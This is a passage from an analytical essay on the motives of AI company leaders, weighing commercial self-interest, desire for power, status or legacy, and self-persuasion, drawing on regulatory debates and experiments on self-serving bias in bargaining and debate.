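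| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | Outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power, and a government power to block dangerous ones | Anthropic wrote it |
| Evaluators inside the companies (September 2026) | Outside staff check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic adopted the practice and wants governments to require it of others |
| A federal framework (September 2026) | National rules for AI | OpenAI supports it |

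OpenAI's record does not look like that of a company trying to shut out competitors with strict rules. When California proposed binding rules in 2024, OpenAI opposed them, as did two much larger companies. It may have changed its mind by 2026, or a single set of federal rules may suit it better. Supporting a "framework" commits the company to very little until Congress has a text to vote on.

Anthropic's record is harder to judge. Amodei says the company tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, and some apply only to the most advanced models. Lawfare also noted that he often says regulation should spare smaller firms. These exemptions do the opposite of what the airline board did, because they let newcomers start up without anyone's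 permission.

They do less for a growing competitor, which would cross the threshold just as it became a serious rival to Anthropic. Amodei wants rules that leave room for open-weights models, but his June essay also says that the government should be able to reverse the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic could comply by switching a model off on its own servers, while an open-weights developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore have to be stricter with open models from the start, even if nobody had drafted the rule to hurt them.

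Karpf's main complaint is that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Suppose Marta, the bridge builder, asks the council to require a safety certificate that only her firm holds. She would gain from the rule, but a builder who sincerely believed in the certificate would also get one first and then ask the council to make it compulsory. Likewise, Anthropic would probably support requiring practices it has already adopted whether its motives were sincere or self-interested.

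It would be more informative if Anthropic backed a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. Amodei's follow-up essay in November may contain one. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf thinks, it has the most to lose from this limit, because AI that improves itself could put the company beyond its competitors' reach. But the limit would also stop a competitor from overtaking it that way.

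Musk also welcomed Amodei's September proposal, and a company that is behind can use a slowdown to catch up. If leading and trailing companies can both gain from the same measure, showing that a supporter would gain from it proves very little about the supporter's motives.

Amodei's own wording gave his critics further grounds for suspicion. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". In most industries, competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products are running a cartel. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption to form one. But someone who sincerely wanted all the companies to slow down would need the same exemption, because a company that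 slows down alone mostly just loses customers to the others.

Karpf makes a more practical objection to the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the law puts them there. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers sitting next to them, he expects them to apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at other companies, but a legal requirement alone would not determine who pays them.

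Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little regulation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argued that a policy of transparency first and binding rules later did not match the dangers Amodei described, and accused the company of watering down bills. Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so early rules might have missed them. His June proposal did call for binding rules. Light disclosure laws are an odd choice for a company that wants to burden its competitors, although they would suit one that wants little regulation itself.

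### The executives who are not worried

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collected what the heads of the richest technology companies had said about extinction from AI by the end of 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Musk was the only current leader among them to say explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. If such warnings were profitable, the other leaders should have given them too.

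Most of the others were dismissive. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that train large models, said AI is "no different than how microwaves work". Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but did not answer the question about extinction.

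This is good evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe benefit any company that sells AI. It is weaker evidence that the people who give warnings are sincere, because their companies were in a different position. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so a slowdown would hurt it whichever AI company was ahead. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had large existing businesses to protect, while OpenAI and Anthropic had little except frontier AI. A reader's reply to the article cited a paper showing how such positions can affect lobbying: GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI, then Microsoft's close partner, argued that developers should not openly release models above a certain threshold.

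Executives who are calm about AI also have interests at stake, so their views don't show what disinterested people would say. The reporter Cade Metz wrote in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI.

Following the same person over time helps separate belief from market position. Altman and Amodei both ran specialized laboratories that needed a great deal of money throughout 2023 and 2024. If warnings raise money for such laboratories, both men had reason to keep warning loudly, but both came to sound more cheerful. Altman said in late 2023 that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and the only specific drawback he named in an essay the following September was changes in the labor market. In October 2024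 Amodei published 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". Amodei's public worry has therefore not grown steadily with his company, and it dipped while Anthropic was still raising money to catch up.

Obsolete's explanation for the dip is also commercial. As the companies grew, they had more to fear from regulation and more reason to sound reassuring. That may be right, but then self-interest explains both the optimism of 2024 and the alarm of 2026, and it would have explained the opposite order just as easily. Sincere changes of mind also fit both years, since by 2026 the leaders could point to much more capable and worse-behaved systems.

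Commercial motives explain the remedies the leaders choose better than they explain the leaders' fear. Someone who believes everything in Amodei's September essay could support several different remedies. Schneier and Sanders would nationalize the laboratories if the markets reject them. Karpf cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Amodei allows that much stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material. But under each of the three steps he proposed in September, Anthropic would keep building and selling frontier models.

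## The view that they want power, status or a place in history

If more money can hardly change a life like Musk's, something else probably keeps him building AI models. Cowen thinks the leaders mostly want power. Other observers think they want the respect of their peers, or a place in history. These motives lead to different choices, and evidence that a leader has one of them doesn't show that he or she has the others.

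### What each motive predicts

A person who wants power can be satisfied even if nobody knows they have it. If Marta the bridge builder wanted power, she would want to make the final decision on where the valley's bridges go, and she would not mind if the mayor cut the ribbon. A chief executive who wanted power would resist an outside veto over new models even if the veto were secret. He would bargain hard over voting shares and board seats, and he would take a dull title that came with real authority.

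Status is relative, so one person can rise only if another falls. A chief executive who wants status cares who gets the credit for a discovery and whose model leads the public rankings. A rival's success lowers his status even when it benefits the world. He might gladly agree to a slowdown that preserved his company's lead.

A person who wants a legacy wants to impress people who mostly have not been born yet. He will give up money for it, and he may put up with being disliked now. Wanting a legacy gives him a selfish reason for caution, because people would remember a founder mainly for any disaster his product caused. But it also gives him a reason to hurry, since later generations are more likely to remember the first person to do something than someone who did it more carefully afterward.

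| Choice | Wants power | Wants status | Wants a legacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a secret outside veto over releases | Refuses | Has little reason to mind | Minds only if it threatens the great achievement |
| Swap authority for a grander title | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts if it frees time for work that will last |
| Help a rival who is about to get there first | Helps in return for a say in how people use the result | Would hate to | Helps if history will record a large share of the credit |
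| Hand the company to an international body, in public | Refuses | Likes the applause, dislikes the loss of rank | Finds it the most tempting |

Hassabis's change of jobs in August 2026 looks like the swap of authority for a title. If he chose the move freely, it is evidence against the idea that he mainly wants power, but if Alphabet pushed him, it is not evidence of what he wants. Outsiders do not know which happened. This kind of uncertainty is usual when applying these predictions, because people seldom face choices as clear as those in the table, and seldom in public when they do.

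### Cowen's model

Cowen set out his model days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, while reading an advance copy of Kevin Roose's book. He took its main theme to be the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom thinks the other two can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen thinks each man sincerely believes the world would be best served if his own company won. He also calls them selfish, but about power rather than money, since all three already have plenty of money. By power he means a general ability to get things done, and he doesn't suggest they intend to coerce anyone. He thinks they hope to win in the market and then have "an immense ability to achieve ends before the others do".

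According to Cowen, the leaders worry about safety but worry even more about losing. He writes that anyone who cites them as authorities on AI should learn from them that "who gets it is the most important thing of all".

In this model, a selfish leader and an altruistic one would act the same way. Suppose a leader thinks that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if his company gets there first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. A new data center would raise his company's chance of winning by ten percentage points. By his estimate, it would then raise the world's chance of a good outcome by two percentage points (a tenth of the 20-point gap). It would also bring him closer to enormous power, so he would have both an altruistic and a selfish reason to build it.

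The saint and the egotist would disagree if the race did harm. Suppose the data center also frightens the rival into cutting short its safety tests, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by three points whoever wins. The saint cancels the project because building it would, on balance, lower that chance by one point. The egotist still builds, as long as he values the power more than he fears the extra risk. They would also disagree if there were a third company that the leader trusted more than his own, since only the saint would want that company to win.

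According to Cowen, Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe they would be the safest winner. If he is right, at least two of them are wrong, and each has settled on the answer most flattering to himself. Cowen sides with none of them and hopes that they will roughly tie for first place, along with Meta and Google, and that the market will stay competitive.

He proposes judging theories about the leaders by how well they explain spending on compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. He notes that the companies were spending more intensely than ever despite all the talk of a pause, and argues that a theory that cannot explain this misses what is going on. The spending is good evidence that the leaders still want to win. It is much weaker evidence that they want power, because a leader who wanted only profit would buy the same chips, and so would one who sincerely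 thought his company was the safest. The spending also does not show that the calls for a slowdown were insincere. Amodei and Altman asked the whole industry to slow down together, and a leader who doubts that the others will agree has reason to keep buying in the meantime.

While at OpenAI, Sutskever showed something of the state of mind that Cowen describes. According to Australian Book Review's review of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he believed OpenAI's mission gave humanity its best chance of reaching AGI safely. He also worried to colleagues that bad actors would steal the technology, and wondered what would happen if they cut off his hand and used it to open a palm scanner. A person who thinks like that will treat keeping the technology in his own laboratory as a safety measure, and will end up with a good deal of power whether or not he wanted it.

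### Roose's portraits

Roose is a contributing writer at *The Atlantic* and a former technology columnist at *The New York Times*. His book, *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cowen's model and VandeHei's three portraits for Axios are both based on the book, so their agreement about the leaders' rivalry is not independent confirmation. VandeHei, who also used Roose's podcast appearances, calls the three men the "survivalist", the "seller" and the "scientist".

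In the portrait of Amodei as the survivalist, he wants control because he fears reckless people. VandeHei adds that Amodei deeply distrusts Altman. This fits Cowen's model. If the portrait is accurate, Amodei should care a lot about who controls advanced AI and fairly little about who gets the credit for it.

The accounts of Altman are mainly about his abilities. Roose credits him with a talent for selling anything to anyone and an unshakable belief that AI will keep improving as companies make it bigger. According to VandeHei, many former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things, which leaves them wondering what, "if anything", he believes at his core. (A law firm investigated his brief dismissal for OpenAI's board and concluded in 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal".) *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz,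 2026) discusses a 16,000-word *New Yorker* investigation that covers how he sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors and the public.

But a gift for selling doesn't reveal a person's motive, since it would be as useful to someone who wanted to cure diseases as to someone who wanted to rule. VandeHei concedes that Altman's purpose is a mystery. Altman similarly conceded, in an October 2026 interview with John Collison published as Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, that his field had not done "a great job of explaining to people why" it thinks the possible harm is worth it. He imagined an ordinary listener who hears of a new industrial revolution and expects to have no job and no control over what comes next.

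The position in the interview's title would be odd for someone who wanted to rule alone, and it fits his argument in June that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI. It also suits the head of a company with strong rivals, since a leader who is unsure of winning has reason to hope that nobody wins outright. It would be better evidence of his motives if he still held it when OpenAI was far ahead.

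Hassabis, the scientist, had expected a laboratory governed by scientists and global leaders to develop modern AI, and to show it to the public only after solving the big problems. He also doubted the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Altman and Amodei built their early leads on that finding. VandeHei writes that selling DeepMind to Google "suffocated" Hassabis, and that he is now scrambling to recapture his "magic and glory".

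Glory suggests a motive of status or legacy. The laboratory Hassabis had imagined fits the same reading, because it would have shared authority with others while leaving scientists like him at the center of the story. So does DeepMind's decision to publish AlphaFold's predicted protein structures for anyone to use, which gave up possible income and won the company great credit. But that decision also helped biologists all over the world, which a person with no interest in credit would have wanted too. Hassabis may well want both the glory and the cures, and the portrait doesn't show what he would do if he had to choose.

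### Comparisons with the atomic bomb

Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2014, saying it might be more dangerous. Amodei and Altman have gone further and compared themselves or their companies with the makers of the bomb.

Amodei's chosen model, Leo Szilard, at first urged other physicists to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that prompted President Roosevelt to start work on a weapon. According to VandeHei, Amodei sees Szilard as a man who decided that once the blueprint was out, America had to build or control the bomb or lose to Nazi Germany. Altman told the reporter Cade Metz, for a 2023 *New York Times* profile, that OpenAI aspired to the Manhattan Project's level of ambition. He also pointed out that he shares a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In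 2015 he had asked Musk in a private email about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI".

Both men evidently think their work is momentous, and Amodei, at least, chose a comparison that emphasizes the danger. The email is better evidence than the interview because Altman wrote it for one reader, though he was also pitching a project to a rich man known to fear AI. Customers would never have noticed the history of the bomb that Amodei gave to new employees, so the gift was not ordinary advertising, but he was still telling recruits that they had joined something historic.

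Such comparisons are poor evidence of which motive is at work. A person could admire Szilard for his fear of Hitler, his influence over a president or his place in the history books. Altman's remarks to Metz were about ambition and a birthday he shares with a famous man, and they sound more like an interest in greatness than like dread. But people mention shared birthdays for fun, so that remark is weak evidence of Altman's character. The comparison is also common now. Roose's publisher describes his subject as "the twenty-first century's Manhattan Project", presumably to help sell the book.

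Szilard's later experience suggests how fear can turn into a wish for control. He helped create the bomb but had no say over its use. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists signed a petition urging restraint, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombs fell on Japan. An AI founder who knows this history might conclude that having a say over a dangerous invention requires keeping control of it. He would then fight for power as an ambitious person would, but only out of fear.

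The physicist Joseph Rotblat took the opposite course. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he resigned in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up trying to make one. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Many had sincerely shared his fear, but it cannot explain why they were still at work the following summer. The war with Japan gave them another reason, and some were absorbed in the physics. If Amodei is racing only because reckless people might win, he should be willing to stop once they no longer can, but no AI leader has yet been in that position.

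### Scoring motives from speeches

Psychologists have a more systematic method than reading portraits. They have long doubted that people can report their own motives accurately, and in the mid-twentieth century David McClelland and his colleagues began asking people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures and then counting the themes. David Winter, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, adapted the method for leaders who would never agree to take the test.

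Winter's coders read a speech or an interview and mark three kinds of imagery. They score power when someone in the text controls, influences or impresses other people, achievement when someone meets a standard of excellence or does something unique, and affiliation when people are warm or friendly toward one another. They then count how often each kind appears per thousand words and compare people who spoke on similar occasions. The theory is that people keep returning to what they care about, even when they are not talking about themselves.

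In *Leader Appeal, Leader Performance, and the Motive Profiles of Leaders and Followers* (1987), Winter applied this to the first inaugural addresses of 34 American presidents, from Washington to Reagan. Truman and Kennedy both scored nearly three standard deviations above the average for power. Presidents who used more power imagery tended to get higher ratings of greatness from historians and were more likely to take the country into war. Success at the polls depended instead on how closely a president's mix of motives matched that of the society around him, which Winter estimated from the popular literature of the period.

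The study was ingenious but had little data. With 34 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily miss a modest relationship or exaggerate one. Winter had one speech for each president, and advisers helped to write many of them. He replied that presidents choose their speechwriters and approve the drafts. The effect of circumstances is harder to rule out. A president who takes office with war approaching will talk about force whatever his character, so his score would reflect the coming war. Historians may also rate wartime presidents more highly because those presidents had more to do.

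The method would also have a weakness when applied to AI leaders, because it counts power imagery toward a speaker's score no matter who holds the power. A warning that a dictator could use AI to control the world would raise the speaker's own score. Amodei often writes about such dangers, so he would probably score far above an executive who talked about helpful assistants and cheaper software. The difference might show only that Amodei worries more about how power could be misused. Winter's power category also includes prestige and reputation, so it combines power and status, which predict different behavior.

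McClelland's distinction between personal and socialized power is closer to the dispute about AI leaders. People seek personal power for themselves and socialized power for a group or a cause. Those with a strong drive for personal power see life as a zero-sum contest, and their stories are full of beaten opponents. People with a socialized drive restrain themselves more, doubt their own strength more and want the people around them to feel strong too. McClelland thought these people made better managers, and that good managers generally wanted power more than they wanted to be liked.

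By Cowen's account, the AI leaders would place themselves firmly in the second group. But almost everyone who seeks power for a cause also thinks the cause has enemies. A founder who believes a reckless rival could end the world will talk about beating that rival, and will sound as if he wants power for himself. Restraint and doubt are better signs, because they are hard to fake for years. Amodei's willingness to list AI companies among the dangers is a small sign of that kind, though he has lost no authority by it so far.

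### Ambition, distrust and explanations that fit everything

Ambition is common among founders of all sorts. McClelland reported in 1965 that, among a group of male college graduates, 83% of those who went into entrepreneurial work had scored high on the achievement motive as students, compared with 21% of those who went into other work. OpenAI's feuds also look ordinary for the technology business. Ftrain's *AI’s Hot, Hot Mess*, another review of *Empire of AI*, describes the departures of Musk and Amodei, the quarrels with Microsoft, and the firing and rehiring of Altman, and calls it all "a corporate tech story as old as time". Cowen agrees, saying he sees a lot of competition and ego and is reminded of Adam Smith.

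Nearly every founder is ambitious, so ambition cannot explain why these founders chose AI, or why Amodei left OpenAI when Altman stayed. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats their ambition as a damning discovery, but it is much less reassuring about the consequences. When founders' egos ruin an ordinary software company, the shareholders lose money. Cowen himself says that the stakes in AI are much higher than usual, so egos no worse than other people's could do far more harm there.

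A wish for control can also come from real distrust, as it may have when OpenAI's founders quarreled in 2017 over who would run the company. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) notes that the billionaire executives behind AI have been fighting about the possibility of rogue AI for a decade or more, so they did not invent the dispute for the share sales of 2026. But people who have competed for the same researchers, money and attention for ten years will distrust one another even if all of them are honest.

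The two motives differ in what would satisfy them. Someone who distrusts Altman should be content if a careful third party took control of OpenAI's technology, but someone who wants power would be content only if he took control himself. This difference disappears when a leader distrusts everybody, including governments and international bodies, because he will hold on to control just as a power-seeker would, with much the same result for the public.

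The most serious weakness of explanations based on power, status and legacy is that they easily fit whatever a leader does. When Amodei calls for a slowdown, a critic can say that he wants to freeze Anthropic's lead (power), look like a statesman (status) or be remembered for giving the warning (legacy). When Anthropic releases a stronger model, the same critic can say that he wants to control the technology, beat Altman or be first. If the critic would have reached the same verdict whatever Amodei did, his actions are not evidence for it.

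Cowen's model is less flexible than that because it implies that a leader may accept limits that bind everyone but will not step aside for a rival while he still has a chance of winning. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. If Altman ever did this for Anthropic, Cowen would have to give up his model. If Altman never does, he may want power, or he may honestly believe that Anthropic does not meet the charter's conditions.

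## The view that they have persuaded themselves

A fourth view of AI leaders is that they believe what they say, and believe it partly because it suits them. For example, a leader who distrusts every rival may have good grounds, or he may have come to distrust them because that lets him keep building. He need not be lying in either case. On this view, leaders' private messages would match their speeches. The bias would have entered earlier, when they chose which objections to look into and which rivals to compare themselves with.

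This view is compatible with much of the other views. The leaders' fear may be real, as Alexander says, even if they also want power, as Cowen says. Motivated reasoning would explain how a person who wants to run the most important company in the world comes to believe sincerely that he should.

People can hold beliefs that suit their jobs without the jobs having caused those beliefs. Research on practicing lawyers finds that they predict better results for their own side than they get. But lawyers choose which side to work for, as Spamann (2024) notes, so the belief may have come first. The founders of AI companies chose their side too. To find out how having a side affects a person's beliefs, researchers have to assign sides at random.

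### Plaintiffs and defendants

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues did this with a lawsuit. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes the experiment. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Pairs of law and public policy students played the two parties. Both students read the same testimony, police reports and maps from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same file. A Texas judge had also read it and decided on an award, which the researchers kept secret.

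Each student privately wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the truth. The pair then had half an hour to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The students kept one real dollar for every $10,000 in the game.

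Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff before they opened the file. The others read it, wrote down their guesses, and learned their sides just before bargaining. Everyone had the same reason to bargain hard once bargaining began, so the pairs differed only in what they had known while reading. Those who had known their sides disagreed more about what was fair and what the judge would do, took longer to settle, and failed to settle more often. The researchers' explanation, which Autor (2006) sets out in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, was that people find it easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

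*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case with 98 business students, all of whom knew their sides from the start. In 26 of the pairs, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $21,800 more on average than defendants did, and nine pairs (35%) failed to settle. The researchers asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Their predictions differed by less than $5,000 on average, and only one pair failed to settle.

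The 1995 result is less secure than its fame suggests. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment using computers. Again, pairs who knew their sides before reading settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called their replication successful because the difference was in the same direction and the students' one-sided weighing of the arguments accounted for it.

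### Debaters

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters, who have more practice at arguing a case and more reason to care about it than students pretending to be motorcyclists. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, on 19 motions. Organizers of such tournaments assign sides at random, and debaters get 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up.

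Just before they spoke, the debaters estimated how likely it was that a factual claim relevant to the motion was true. In the debate on whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, the claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought Europe's passport-free zone did their country more harm than good. The debaters also estimated the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Because their own room was excluded, this answer measured their confidence in the case, not in their own talent. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

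Debaters who had spent 15 minutes with an assigned side were more likely to believe facts that helped it and more confident that it would win in other debates. On each measure, the gap between the two sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation, or about five percentage points if people's estimates typically varied by 20. This gap was about a fifth as large as the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. The assigned side made little difference to how debaters divided money between charities.

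The bias was small but hard to remove. It was about as large after debaters had listened to the other side's arguments for an hour. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros did not clearly reduce it. The factual beliefs of more experienced and successful debaters shifted less, but these debaters became just as overconfident in their side.

It is hard to say how large the effect would be in a chief executive. It could be larger, because Amodei has argued for Anthropic for more than five years, with his fortune and reputation at stake, while a debater changes sides several times in a weekend. But he has also had years in which events could correct his views, and he has a stronger reason to be accurate than the debaters' 50 euros, since he may die if he is wrong about the danger.

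Amodei and Altman judged the danger of AI before they had companies, much as some students in the lawsuit experiment read the file before they had a side. But they could judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI was more careful than its rivals only once they were running it. Their early writings are therefore much stronger evidence against self-persuasion about the danger of AI than about their being the right people to build it.

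### Believing one's own pitch

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that natural selection might favor self-deception because it helps people deceive others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea at length in 2011. A liar has to remember two versions of events while controlling his face and voice, and the strain can give him away. Someone who believes the falsehood avoids that strain, and if the truth comes out, people forgive him more readily because he made an honest mistake. By this reasoning, a founder who has to convince investors, recruits and ministers that his laboratory is the safe one will be most persuasive if he believes it himself.

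Some experiments support this view. Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident in it. The researchers also raised or lowered people's confidence directly, and found that more confident people were more persuasive. At debating tournaments, debaters whose opinions happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores, although people may also argue better when they have thought about a position before.

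The main criticism is that people are bad at catching liars. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many studies and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. If ordinary lying usually works, believing one's own lies brings little advantage, and being wrong about the world leads to worse decisions. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most such studies use strangers who tell unimportant lies and face no questions. That reply applies fairly well to AI leaders, whose investors and colleagues can question them for years.

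Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the bias to the way debaters prepare, so it may not need an evolutionary purpose. Debaters spend their 15 minutes thinking up arguments for one side, end up with more arguments for that side, and don't allow for the fact that it was the only side they worked on. A chief executive with a policy staff and a communications department could develop the same bias, because he hears good arguments for his company all day.

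### "Someone will build it anyway"

One argument in AI is especially open to this kind of bias. Someone is going to build AGI, it says, so it had better be us. Altman used a version of it in a private email to Musk in 2015, and Amodei's comparison of himself with Szilard implies another. It has five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI before long, whether or not we do.
2. How well that goes depends on how careful the builder is.
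3. We are more careful than whoever would get there first without us.
4. The good we do by perhaps winning outweighs the harm we do by racing.
5. Nothing else we could do with the same money and talent would help more.

Anyone who accepts all five premises, and who thinks people should do what helps most, has to accept the conclusion. The conclusion depends on every one of them. If nobody else were going to build AGI, the careful company would be creating the danger it wants to manage. If campaigning for a treaty or working for a careful competitor would help more, founding another laboratory would be a mistake, however careful its founders were.

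The premise that somebody will build AGI anyway is partly self-fulfilling. Suppose five companies are building it, each only because the other four are. Each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change nothing, but all five could stop together. A leader who believes this should keep building while pressing for a joint agreement, which is roughly what Amodei and Altman did in the autumn of 2026. A leader who wanted to keep building and expected no agreement would do the same.

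The argument depends most on the claim to be more careful than the others, as the invented data center shows. Its owner estimated that it would raise the chance of AI turning out well by two percentage points, because he thought a good outcome was 20 points more likely in his hands than in a rival's. If building it also makes everybody hurry, and that lowers the chance by one point, there is still a net gain of one point and he should go ahead.

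Now suppose that he has flattered himself and his real advantage is four points. The data center adds only 0.4 points and still subtracts one, so the world would be better off without it, even though he is more careful than his rivals. With these numbers, he has to be at least ten points better to break even. A founder therefore has to be right about how much more careful he is, which is difficult for anyone to judge about himself.

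There is no agreed measure of carefulness. A chief executive knows his own good intentions and the names of his safety researchers, but he knows his rivals mostly through their products and scandals. Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues expected self-serving judgments to be common where the evidence is plentiful and ambiguous, as it is here.

He can also choose whom to compare himself with. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own, and each tended to name districts that favored its own case. An AI leader can do the same, since almost any American laboratory looks responsible beside the most reckless competitor its founder can imagine. The argument requires comparing the company with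 whoever would take its place. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, many of its customers and researchers would presumably go to OpenAI and Google, so Amodei needs to be more careful than those companies, not just more careful than a hypothetical dictator.

### Everyone is the safest

Cowen's three rivals cannot all be the safest. If the heads of five companies each claimed to be the safest, at most one could be right, and an observer who knew nothing else about them could give each claim no more than a one in five chance of being true. A leader who notices that four equally intelligent people have reached the same flattering conclusion about themselves should be less sure of his own.

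The contradiction is slightly less damaging than it looks. For the argument to work, a company has to be sufficiently safer than the company that would otherwise win, not the safest of all, and four out of five companies could all be safer than the fifth. But then each of the four has to show that the fifth was likely to win without it, which is harder to believe when the other three are also ahead of the fifth.

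The leaders may also mean different things by "safe". One may worry mostly about an AI that escapes human control, and another about an obedient AI that lets a company or a government rule everyone else. Each could be the best by his own standard, just as two drivers may both think themselves better than average, one because he has quick reflexes and the other because he never speeds. Their beliefs would then be consistent with each other, but a leader who can choose the standard has another way to reach the conclusion he wants.

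Distrust of this kind also produces new competitors. Worry about Google helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and people who fell out with OpenAI's leadership started Anthropic and xAI. A founder who estimates the harm from racing should therefore include the companies that others will start because they distrust him, which are easy for him to overlook because he thinks he can be trusted.

### A story that stretches

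Writers on internet forums about AI safety apply the idea to whole companies. In the harshest version, most people at a frontier company sincerely see themselves as responsible, and the company does fund safety research and adopt cautious policies, but only while these require little sacrifice. When caution threatens the company's competitive position, its leaders abandon it, and the company's account of itself changes until this looks like the responsible choice.

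A company's outlook can drift toward whatever keeps it ahead of its competitors without anyone changing their mind. Employees who cannot accept the new outlook resign, and people who would have objected to it never apply. Those who remain can be honest about what they believe. An employee of a frontier company objected in one of these discussions that people can also stay and disagree with their employer. He added that some safety work costs a company little and greatly benefits everyone else.

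Other participants replied that staying in the lead can really be necessary for doing good. They argued that a laboratory can't protect anyone if it goes bankrupt, while a leading one can show that a precaution is affordable, speak to governments with authority, and take inexpensive safety measures that its replacement would skip. One of them also found it worrying that employees of so many companies believe this about their own.

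Marta, the bridge builder, could reason the same way. Suppose a rival firm uses cheap bolts. Marta inspects every bridge three times, but she will lose the next contract unless she cuts her price, so she drops the third inspection. She may well be right to, because the valley would otherwise get a bridge with cheap bolts. The next year the rival cuts its price again and she drops the second inspection, and the year after that she starts buying cheaper bolts herself. At every step she is still a little better than the rival and her argument is sound, but she ends up building the kind of bridge she went into business to prevent.

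The reply is therefore correct as far as it goes, but it sets no limit. Marta could set one by writing down, before the next round of bidding, which corner she would not cut even if it meant losing a contract. The forum writers' claim also needs a limit, since they can say of any safety measure a company takes that it must have required little sacrifice. The writer who made the claim most strongly could think of only one event in four years that counted against it, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

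### A charge that fits everyone

The claim that a leader has persuaded himself is hard to refute. Private messages that contradict his speeches let a critic call him a liar, but even if they match, the critic can say he has fooled himself. Babcock and her colleagues could detect the bias because they had two groups with the same file, one of which had read it without taking sides. Nobody can check what Amodei would believe if he had stayed in biophysics. The closest comparison is with former colleagues who saw the same evidence and left, but they also chose a side.

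The idea also applies to the people who use it. A journalist with a book about ruthless founders has something to lose if the founders turn out to be decent. So does the head of a charity that raises money by warning about them, or a forum writer known for having seen through them. They usually have far less money at stake than a founder does, but a person whose friends and readers all hold one opinion can lose a lot by giving it up.

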